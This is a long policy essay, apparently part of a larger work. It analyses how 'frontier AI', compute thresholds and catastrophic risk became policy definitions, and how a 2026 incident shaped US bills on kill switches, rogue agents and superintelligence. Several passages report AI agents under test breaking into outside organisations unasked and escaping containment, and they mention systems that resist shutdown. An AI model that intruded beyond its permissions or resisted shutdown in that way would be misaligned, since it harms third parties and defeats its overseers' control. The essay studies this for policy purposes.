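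Critics could answer that OpenAI simply contained its model badly. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) similarly argues that words such as "conspiracy" make the agents sound human and distract from OpenAI's own failures. This is fair, but those were failures by a developer before release, and the July paper proposed placing duties on developers at that stage.

Another detail of the same attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about harm to defenders. According to Platformer, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made the companies limit the models' cyber capabilities. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead.

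Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, takes both lessons. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of matching a given capability falls so quickly that keeping it out of people's hands can't work for long. But after the attack, she wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it exposed a "huge blind spot" in AI policy.

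This objection concerns the definition itself, which treats misuse and loss of control as two dangers of the same model. Defences outside the model look strongest against misuse, since attackers will eventually get a capable model from somewhere. They are less adequate when a model escapes control during development, because only the developer can prevent that.

### Speculation that hardens into fact

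Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read 31 texts about AI by developers, investors, journalists and others, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, ten as catastrophist, five as critical and three as mixed. The enthusiasts and the catastrophists disagreed about whether AI would save or ruin us, but both tended to describe a single future that was arriving fast. If they were right about that, voters would have no alternatives to choose between and no time to deliberate.

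Some of the technical evidence in their paper, such as GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic, has dated quickly. The political argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because even a correct forecast can be used to shut people out of a decision.

The July paper is a poor example of false certainty, because it isn't among the 31 texts and it expressed a good deal of doubt about its own definition. Most of that doubt disappeared later. In California, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. Leicht had noticed officials forgetting caveats in much the same way. So this complaint is mostly about how the term is used, though a term that names a class of models probably makes the doubt easier to forget.

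The word "speculative" can also stay in use after the evidence has changed. It described the evidence for loss of control reasonably well in 2023, and critics who still use it should check whether it does now.

### What the definition leaves alone

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political scientist, developed a method for finding out what a policy takes for granted. She works backwards from the proposed remedy to what the policy represents the problem to be. If a government offers women training so that more of them reach senior jobs, it has represented the problem as their lack of training, and how employers promote people goes unexamined. Her other questions include what the representation assumes, how it came about, what it does not treat as a problem, and what effects it has.

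The remedies in the July paper are tests, reporting, security and, for the riskiest work, licences. These remedies imply that the problem is a capability that a developer did not expect and may fail to contain. This view of the problem assumes that companies will go on building more capable models, and that a careful developer can usually find the danger by looking for it. It leaves unquestioned who decides to build these models, who owns them, and whose work and data went into them. A government could refuse a licence only on grounds of public safety, so it would have no reason to object to a model that passed every test and then put a million people out of work.

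Bacchi's method also draws attention to who was not heard. None of the July paper's authors came from a trade union or a civil-rights group. Bristow and colleagues note that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to people in the global South. Adding bias to the frontier definition would therefore not satisfy every critic.

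But every problem definition leaves something out. A law that defined the problem as discrimination would not cover pathogens, and Bacchi tells analysts to apply her questions to their own proposals too. Anderljung and colleagues did not intend their definition to stand alone, but its omissions became more serious when the British government named a taskforce after it and organised a summit around it.

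Some omissions could be fixed without changing a definition. For instance, the European Commission could open its complaints channel to rejected job applicants and keep the current definition of systemic risk.

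## How incidents change a definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a program that carries out tasks without a person directing each step.) By November, members of Congress had proposed bills on kill switches, "rogue" agents and superintelligence. Much of the vocabulary was older than the attack, which changed some parts of Washington's definition of the problem much more than others.

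### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a politician's own experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, wanted something he could measure. His 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm must fall mainly on one area or "community of interest", and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

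DeLeo, Birkland and their co-authors checked COVID-19 against this list. The pandemic was certainly harmful, but it was global, it wasn't sudden, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still dominated the agenda. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in cases was associated with roughly 70 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. So an event can fail most of the criteria and still get Congress's attention.

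Attention to an incident doesn't always lead to a law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, and rarely because of a single event.

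*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often mobilise after a disaster, some to expand the issue and others to contain it. Birkland later became more doubtful that events teach people what the real problem is. His conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) argues that a large event becomes a symbol, and that groups then give it whatever meaning suits their goals. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but he doesn't think it creates policy by itself.

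### Preparing for a crisis, or waiting for one

If groups supply the meaning, those that have already written a definition and a proposal should have an advantage. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm argues that AI safety advocates should therefore circulate both before a crisis, and gives three American precedents. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law that drew heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act.

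These examples fit Kingdon's theory well, but the writer picked three successes, and a fair test would also count proposals that were ready when a crisis came but didn't become law. The essay concedes that all three laws came from relationships inside government, which makes them weaker precedents for outside advocates. The SolarWinds law also didn't pass until 2022, so having a proposal ready didn't make Congress act quickly.

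In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht objects to any strategy that depends on a shock. Near-misses rarely make national headlines. When AI does contribute to a cyberattack or an outbreak, investigators may not establish its role until attention has moved on. The first big shock could also concern deepfakes or jobs. Politicians would then consult different experts and take positions that would be hard to change later. Leicht recommends getting better at tracing harms to AI and building alliances with groups that an unexpected crisis might make important. Both writers favour preparation, but Leicht doubts that anyone can know which crisis to prepare for.

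### The Hugging Face attack as a test

According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

The attack fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden, although safety researchers had warned of something like it, and it affected a recognisable community of AI companies and their users. It was harmful mostly because it revealed possible future harm. Whether it meets the timing criterion is less clear, since OpenAI told the European Commission shortly before it told the public. Anthropic's disclosure made such events look less rare, which may have helped to open a policy window if windows do open through accumulated experience.

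Leicht's predictions were less accurate at first. The attack was closer to a near-miss than a catastrophe, but it still made national news, and OpenAI traced it to AI within days. It was probably easy to trace because the developer had its own records of what the agents had done. If a criminal had used a stolen model, the AI's role could have stayed hidden for much longer, as Leicht expected.

Birkland's account seems to fit the outcome better. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill from the bipartisan package had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said four days earlier that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House was about to recess until after the elections. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, joined 106 colleagues in asking Johnson to cancel the recess. In Birkland's account, delay helps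 people who want to contain an issue, because alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. But he looks for an event's effects over about two years, so it is too early to say that this event has failed.

### From misuse to agents

Most of the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023 involve people using a model to do harm, and California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large harms. The Hugging Face attack fits neither well, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company and the damage was far below California's threshold. A legislator who thought the attack was serious therefore had a reason to look for other terms. The main federal proposals that followed are listed below, with the FRONTIER Act for comparison.

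| Text | Date in 2026 | What it treats as dangerous | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Catastrophic risk from a frontier model | Audits and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | A system that nobody can stop | A working means of shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September | A system that matches people or could overpower them | A ban, a pause and a new agency |
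| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | Agents that act without anyone noticing | Standards for finding and controlling agents |
| FRONTIER Act redraft | Reported in November | Also AI that helps to build new AI | Disclosure and audits of that work |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of suspending them or shutting them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The main duty is to make sure people can stop a system, so a developer could violate that duty even if its model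 had never helped anyone with a weapon.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would change who has to act by directing the standards institute NIST to write guidance for organisations that use agents. The guidance would cover how to track agents, check who built them and monitor what they do. It would apply to an employer that lets an agent sort job applications, but it would mainly help the employer notice when the agent exceeds its permissions. An agent can mark down applicants from one ethnic group without exceeding those permissions.

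The word "rogue" also suggests that the agent is at fault, which brings the story closer to what Stone calls an accident. Other bills put the responsibility back on people. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by agents sue the companies that built or operated those agents.

### A definition of superintelligence

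*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, went furthest. Its summary defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be given, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban companies from developing or deploying such a system, and they would have to pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

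"Superintelligence" usually means intelligence well beyond the human level, but the first part of the bill's definition requires only that a system match people, roughly what others call artificial general intelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale.

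Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria from the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced later that month. They include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The second describes what happened at Hugging Face. If meeting one criterion were enough, the agents that did it would already be legally superintelligent, but if a system had to meet all of them, the ban might not cover anything that exists. The bill's pause is easier to apply because, although the bill replaces the frontier definition, the pause still uses a compute threshold. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same number as in the EU AI Act.

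The other new term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose self-improvement work and have it audited. It would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal one. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

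The research process becomes part of the problem when a company uses AI to design its next model. The July 2023 definition of frontier AI is based on what a particular model could do to the public, but this research could be under way before the next model exists to be tested. A regulator would need to know how much of the work people still direct.

### What was already moving

Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from their draft of 4 June, though its timing might suggest a response to the attack. News of OpenAI's role broke in the week they introduced the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) noted. The June draft already counted harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophic risk, Broadband Breakfast reported at the time. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that she decided to support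 the draft after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. If one event prompted her support, it was that company's statement about a capability, made well before the attack.

The Kill Switch Act appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, three days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. Its sponsors could have written it in three days, but the idea was at least two years old, since SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

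The term "superintelligence" was also in use in Congress before July. A draft moratorium on new data centres, dated 24 March 2026, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The incidents may have helped move Sanders from quoting that call to proposing a ban, but the release of stronger models may have too.

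The term "recursive self-improvement" is even harder to trace to the attack, because the agents broke into another company and did not build a successor. It more likely came from AI companies' reports over the preceding months that their models were doing a growing share of their research. The redraft's softer position on state laws probably had more to do with the elections, after which Trahan had less need for a Republican partner.

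The attack probably did cause a smaller set of changes. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it as an example when they announced their bill. In August, it prompted Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to ask for language on containing models in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. These changes concern agents, containment and reporting, where the existing definition had the clearest gaps. They fit Birkland's later view that events speed up trends more than they start them.

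### "Super Intelligence" at the White House

The Trump administration's documents stopped mentioning loss of control in 2025, perhaps because officials had no incidents to cite. The attack is also a test of that guess.

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. Eleven days later, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). On 29 September Trump, who has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors,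 according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

An administration that had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute thus adopted a term that safety researchers had used for years as a warning, but it did not adopt their conclusion. Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, while under the accord American companies will go on building it and check themselves. The incident channel comes closest to supporting the guess about evidence, since it is based on the assumption that governments may need to tell each other when an AI system causes trouble. But Trump made his "hoax" remark after two months of news about the attack, so a lack of incidents can't be the whole reason he rejected the stronger claim.

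### Data centres and the November vote

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is not clear evidence of a mandate on AI safety, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters worried about an agent escaping control would have given the same answer as voters worried about their electricity bills.

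Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 ballot measures that passed to restrict data centres, while Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 passed. Landes says the main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Wiblin, who wants strong AI laws, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against Republicans (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

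Americans also worry about the technology itself, and 64 per cent said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. But a data centre has a specific location and a planning hearing, and neighbours can vote to stop it. Imperial's test requires a problem to have an available remedy, so a data centre qualifies better as a local problem than superintelligence does.

Some politicians tried to join the two worries. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre moratorium in March, they presented it as a pause to protect "the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). This was skilful because the same measure appeals to voters with either worry. But it also carries a risk that Leicht described, that if the first surge of public interest is about electricity, Congress may respond with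 rules on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for households from data centres' energy costs, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee.

People also use other events to promote competing definitions of the problem. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent renewed a push for tighter chip export controls, which treat AI as a strategic asset. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew a different lesson from the scandal, saying it showed that technology billionaires can't police themselves.

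A safety bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, including at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supports it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, 11 and 31 more than the Democrats will have. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might win majorities that large. Members who disagree about superintelligence could still vote for any of these. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be a new House member, and his programme still uses the older term "catastrophic risk".

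## Whether a definition outlasts the policy it produced

Defining a problem may matter more than winning any particular law, because the definition stays in use after presidents revoke orders and governors veto bills. Biden's AI order gives this claim some support. It lasted less than fifteen months, but California has since enacted the order's compute threshold and members of Congress have copied it. However, people can state the claim so loosely that no evidence could count against it, for example by treating any appearance of the word "frontier" in a government document in 2035 as a success.

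A version that could fail needs a deadline and a use. Suppose a definition outlasts its first policy if, within two years of that policy's end, another official text uses it in roughly the original sense to decide who has a duty or what a government may do. Two years is arbitrary, though Birkland looks for the effects of a disaster over about the same period. Giving credit to the people who wrote the definition takes a further step, since somebody else might have supplied much the same thing. The claim therefore needs four measures:

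- persistence, or whether officials still use the definition after its first instrument has gone;
- fidelity, or how much of the original content they keep;
- consequence, or whether any duty or power depends on it;
- replaceability, or who else would have supplied it, and when.

Dates are mostly enough to show whether a definition has persisted. To judge how closely a later law follows it, a reader can split the definition into parts and look for each one in the law. The July 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues had three parts: a highly capable foundation model, capabilities it "could" have, and severe risks to public safety. California's SB 53 keeps the foundation model, replaces the possible capabilities with a compute threshold, and moves the severe risks into a separate definition of catastrophic risk.

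Replacing part of a definition and checking whether anyone's duties change is a fairly good test of whether that part has consequences. If California replaced "frontier model" with "type A model" throughout SB 53, every company would have the same duties as before. If it raised the training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, some companies would probably no longer be covered. The test guards against treating a word's appearance in a document as evidence of its effect, which is an easy mistake to make because software can count words in thousands of documents. By word count, Trump's order on exporting American AI would be a success for safety researchers, since it contains "frontier".

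Replaceability is much the hardest to judge, because it concerns something that didn't happen.

### Why a definition might last

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change abruptly. Their answer relies largely on the "policy image", the way people understand and discuss a policy. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that a small circle of officials and interest groups can keep control of a subject by maintaining one image of it. They present the problem as largely solved, or as too dull or technical for outsiders. Members settle their disputes inside the circle because a wider audience would dilute their influence.

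A compute threshold is the kind of subject such a circle handles. Hardly any voters have a view on whether 10^26 operations should include the computation used for synthetic data, and those who do mostly work for developers, testing bodies or law firms. Cairney adds that this arrangement holds whichever party governs, because ministers can attend to only a few subjects and leave the rest to officials. The testing of AI models fits this account, since it continued in Washington after 2025 under another name, but the reporting duty does not, since Trump ended it on his first day.

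An image can also turn against the people who maintain it. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* recounts how negative perceptions of nuclear power grew rapidly, drew in new participants and helped end the Atomic Energy Commission's protected position. AI safety advocates are in an odd position because their own definition supplies the negative image. A wider conflict may help them at first, but new participants bring their own concerns. In November 2026, many of them were worried about data centres and electricity bills.

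One policy change can also lead to others. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give two American examples. States took the lead on welfare reform, and the attorney general of Mississippi promoted new legal theories against tobacco companies. Others copied both, and these local decisions led to national changes. The spread of California's definition to New York and then into a federal bill looks like the same process, although Baumgartner and Jones say that such momentum may be temporary.

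Political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies give people resources and incentives, as well as information and cues that encourage a particular interpretation of events. Both effects could protect California's definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would earn their living by checking plans for catastrophic risk, so they would have a reason to defend that category. Companies' reports would also create a record of incidents that fit the definition. After five years, a legislator could look up how often developers had lost control of a model, but she would find nothing in the same files about biased hiring. She might reasonably conclude that loss of control was the bigger problem.

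A definition can last without being a good one. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008), a summary of Pierson's later work, repeats a point he took from the economist Douglass North, that people adapt to whatever institutions they have and learn to be good pirates if those institutions reward piracy.

The last reason is that linked laws are hard to rewrite. If California changed its compute threshold, a company with one safety framework for both states could be covered in California and exempt in New York. The company would lobby against the change, and so might officials who share guidance with the other state. If three states had linked laws, two more legislatures would have to amend theirs to make them match again.

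This protection is weaker than it looks. The states copied each other's text, and a copy doesn't update when the original does, so the definitions can come to differ without anyone deciding it. Congress could also preempt all three at once. Executive orders have almost no such protection, as the list of 78 revocations in January 2025 showed.

### Boredom and borrowed labels

The best-known reason to expect a definition to fade is that people lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis in American domestic life reflects a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom" far more than any change in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists care about the problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm about solving it, realises what a solution would cost, and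 gradually turns to something else. In the last stage the problem remains but gets only occasional attention.

AI safety in the United States roughly followed this course between 2023 and early 2025. The veto of SB 1047 marked the point where the costs became hard to ignore. But attention returned in 2026. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) quotes Downs's view that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort afterwards than those nobody has discovered yet.

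Peters and Hogwood tested this with the *United States Government Manual*. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the federal government created, abolished or replaced an organisation, and sorted them by subject and decade. Nearly every subject had a clear peak. In subjects with enough years before and after the peak decade to compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. After a peak, the federal government also tended to replace organisations more often than it abolished them. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

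In Peters and Hogwood's categories, the AI Safety Institute's change into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was a succession, where a new body takes over a similar problem. Succession is the usual outcome. The federal government was also growing through most of those fifty years, which would have raised activity after a peak in any case. Peters and Hogwood also warn that an organisation can stay the same while its policy changes, as when the Army Corps of Engineers took a new approach to the environment with almost no change in its structure. The survival of an institution is therefore good evidence that government still works on a problem, but poor evidence that it still defines the problem the same way.

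Other people can also capture a successful term and use its goodwill for purposes that the people who introduced it would dislike. The Trump administration did this with both "frontier" and "superintelligence". Capture is probably a bigger danger than boredom for a definition that has already reached government, because it looks like success from the outside.

### Five definitions scored

The scores below are judgements about the situation in November 2026. A definition is rated "easy" to replace if somebody else would probably have supplied a similar one soon, and its authors therefore get less credit for it.

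| Definition | Persistence | Fidelity | Consequence | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | High: used in state law and a 2026 federal order | Low: the danger test comes and goes | Low for the word itself | Easy for the word, harder for the danger test |
| 10^26 operations | High: in California law eight months after the revocation | High for the figure, lower for how to count it | High: decides which developers have duties | Easy |
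| Catastrophic risk | Untested: SB 53 is still in force | Fairly high since California; disinformation dropped since 2023 | High: decides what companies plan for, and perhaps when government may step in | Mixed: easy for weapons and hacking, harder for loss of control |
| Systemic risk | Untested: the EU Act is still in force | Low compared with finance | High: carries extra duties in the EU | Easy for the label, mixed for the content |
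| Extinction risk | Only in public debate | High: it began as one sentence | None so far | Easy: the warnings are much older than 2023 |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because a high score for fidelity can't make up for having no consequence. The warning about extinction has kept its meaning, but no enacted law gives a company a duty in those terms. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest, with its reference to the disempowerment of humanity.

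Two of the five definitions have not been tested, because nobody has repealed the law that first used them. There is some indirect evidence that "catastrophic risk" lasts, since much of its content was in SB 1047 and survived the veto. Of the two that have clearly been tested, the term "frontier AI" lasted but its meaning changed, and the compute figure lasted. The clearest survivor is therefore a number, which is awkward for anyone who believes in the power of definitions. Nobody can tell from 10^26 alone what is wrong, who is responsible or what to do, and the figure entered law without the paper's explanation.

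The five in the table are also a biased sample. They were included because they became prominent enough to study, and this survivorship bias makes defining problems look effective. A presidential order attached a reporting duty to "dual-use foundation model", but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act kept the order's compute threshold and used a different name. "Highly capable foundation model" was arguably the better term, but it gained little use as a legal category. A fairer test would pick definitions at random from LawAI's list of 101 and count how many ever determined a legal duty, which would surely be a small share.

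### A bank threshold and a temperature

Older policies have had time to run their course, and two of them also turned a large, vague danger into a round number.

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter rules on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, these banks had to pass stress tests, plan how to wind themselves down if they failed, and limit how much they could lose if another firm collapsed. The threshold used size as a proxy for complexity and interconnectedness, which many economists thought were the real danger. Size is far easier to measure and usually goes with both.

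By 2017 the threshold of $50 billion in assets covered about 30 American banks, and some members of Congress thought this was too many. The Congressional Research Service looked for a natural gap in size between dangerous and harmless banks and found none, because each bank was only slightly bigger than the next. They ranged from CIT Group, at the threshold, to JPMorgan Chase, which had about fifty times as much.

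In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, in two stages. The bill passed 258 to 159 in the House and 67 to 31 in the Senate, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. Congress exempted banks below $100 billion from nearly all the stricter rules, according to Labonte (2019) in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The Federal Reserve could still apply most of the rules, case by case, to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks that regulators had labelled globally important stayed covered whatever their size.

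The original threshold lasted eight years, but the law still requires stricter rules for the largest banks. Labonte lists Silicon Valley Bank among the banks no longer covered. The bank later grew past $200 billion and failed in March 2023, and regulators protected all its depositors, citing systemic risk. The failure suggests that a bank below the new automatic threshold could still be systemically important when it failed, though it doesn't prove that the old threshold would have saved Silicon Valley Bank.

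The MIT Climate Portal traces the two-degree climate target to William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, who suggested in the mid-1970s that warming of more than two degrees Celsius would take the climate outside anything human civilisation had known. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* also traces the idea to a pair of his papers. *Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) describes the source as "a marginal remark". *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) credits a wider group of scientists and economists who were developing rules of thumb for thinking about climate policy.

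Governments took about twenty years to adopt the two-degree limit. The 1992 United Nations climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no temperature. In June 1996, the EU's environment ministers agreed to limit warming to two degrees and to keep carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million (DeSmog, 2022). The UN adopted the temperature limit in 2010. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept it as an upper limit while aiming for 1.5 degrees, but included no figure for parts per million.

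The two-degree target is more persistent than anything in AI policy, but much weaker in its consequences. *2°C* (2011), a history of the target from the French research institute IDDRI, describes it as all the negotiating parties could agree on, and as the most readable formulation but also the vaguest and least directly binding. The target does not specify which power stations should close, and a government can keep endorsing it after missing its own emissions goals.

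The bank threshold cost particular firms money, so they had a strong reason to want it changed, whereas no company has to do anything when warming reaches two degrees. If that explains why the first number moved and the second stayed, a definition lasts best when little depends on it, which is awkward for people who want definitions to both last and have consequences. Two cases can't establish this, but they suggest what to look for with the compute threshold. So far it has triggered mostly reports and published plans. If Congress also attaches emergency shutdown orders to it, developers will have a stronger reason to fight over the figure, and by analogy with the banks it should rise. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it.

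### Who else would have supplied it

Kingdon would have been wary of tracing these terms to their origins. He thought such a search never ends, since every source has sources of its own, and that it is more useful to ask why an idea took hold when it did. Much of the evidence here supports him. The terms "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "dual-use" were all older than the July paper. The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 and the Americans set theirs at 10^26, so the exact figure can't have mattered much, although the idea of a compute threshold probably reached Brussels from the same circle of researchers.

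The best evidence on the other side is how closely later legal texts match the 2023 paper, especially on evading human control. The match shows where the wording came from, but not what the drafters would have written without the paper.

Other people were trying to define the same problem that summer, and their work gives a rough idea of the alternatives. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, would have required developers of foundation models to address a wide range of risks, including risks to health and the rule of law. This was a serious definition, and loss of control wasn't one of its headings. By the end of July, companies had also promised the White House to test for several of the dangers in the July paper, and the Frontier Model Forum had published its own definition.

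A government without the July paper could therefore have found another definition of an advanced model within weeks, and most of the list of dangers too. Loss of control is different, because nearly everyone likely to raise it belonged to the same research community. Even the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues is hardly an independent source, because it shares authors with the July paper.

If that one paper had not been written, a colleague would probably have written something similar before long. But without the whole community, officials might not have put loss of control into law until they had an incident to explain, which could have meant waiting until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This comparison is somewhat artificial, because the same community also helped build the companies and the tests, so a world without it would differ in many other ways.

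Political events created the demand for a definition of frontier AI. ChatGPT made ministers want to act, and Sunak had announced his summit before the July paper came out. Similarly, Congress wanted a threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act because Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and someone then chose $50 billion. The people who wrote the frontier definition therefore deserve credit only for the difference between what governments adopted and what they would otherwise have adopted from someone else.

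### An estimate in months

One simple way to measure that difference is to multiply the number of months the definition arrived ahead of its likely substitute by the share of the law's duties that depend on the definition and would not have existed under the substitute. The result is the extra regulation, counted in months of the whole law. If a tenth of a law's duties began three months sooner, the gain would be 0.3 months of the full law, or about nine days.

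All four inputs are assumptions. The low figure for the head start is three months, because close alternatives appeared within weeks but officials would have needed some time to turn them into legal text. The high figure, 36 months, runs from the July 2023 paper to the Hugging Face attack. A share of 10 per cent suits a broad text like Biden's order, where the dual-use clause was a small part. A share of 50 per cent suits a law like SB 53, where every duty needs some definition of a frontier developer but many of the duties would have worked with a different one.

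| | Three months earlier (low assumption) | 36 months earlier (high assumption) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of duties (low assumption) | 0.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 50 per cent of duties (high assumption) | 1.5 months | 18 months |

The highest result is sixty times the lowest, which is too wide a range to treat a figure from the middle as a finding. The table is more useful for showing where the disagreement is. Going from the low to the high estimate of the head start multiplies the result by twelve, while doing so for the share of duties multiplies it by five. People who disagree about how much SB 53 owes to the July paper would probably do better to argue first about how soon anyone else would have written it.

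The calculation treats all duties as equally valuable and doesn't measure whether having them earlier was good. Someone who thinks the frontier definition displaced a better one that also covered discrimination should count those months as a loss. The calculation also assumes that the substitute would eventually have produced the same law. If Pierson is right about how people adapt to existing policies, whichever definition comes first may shape later laws for decades, and a three-month head start could matter far more than 0.3 suggests.

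Drafting records could narrow the range considerably. If a version of Biden's order from before July 2023 already mentioned evading human control, the paper's head start on that point would fall to about zero. If the phrase first appears in a draft written after the paper, and the officials involved remember no other source, the high figure becomes easier to defend. Interviews with the drafters would also help, though after three years they may remember their own contributions best.
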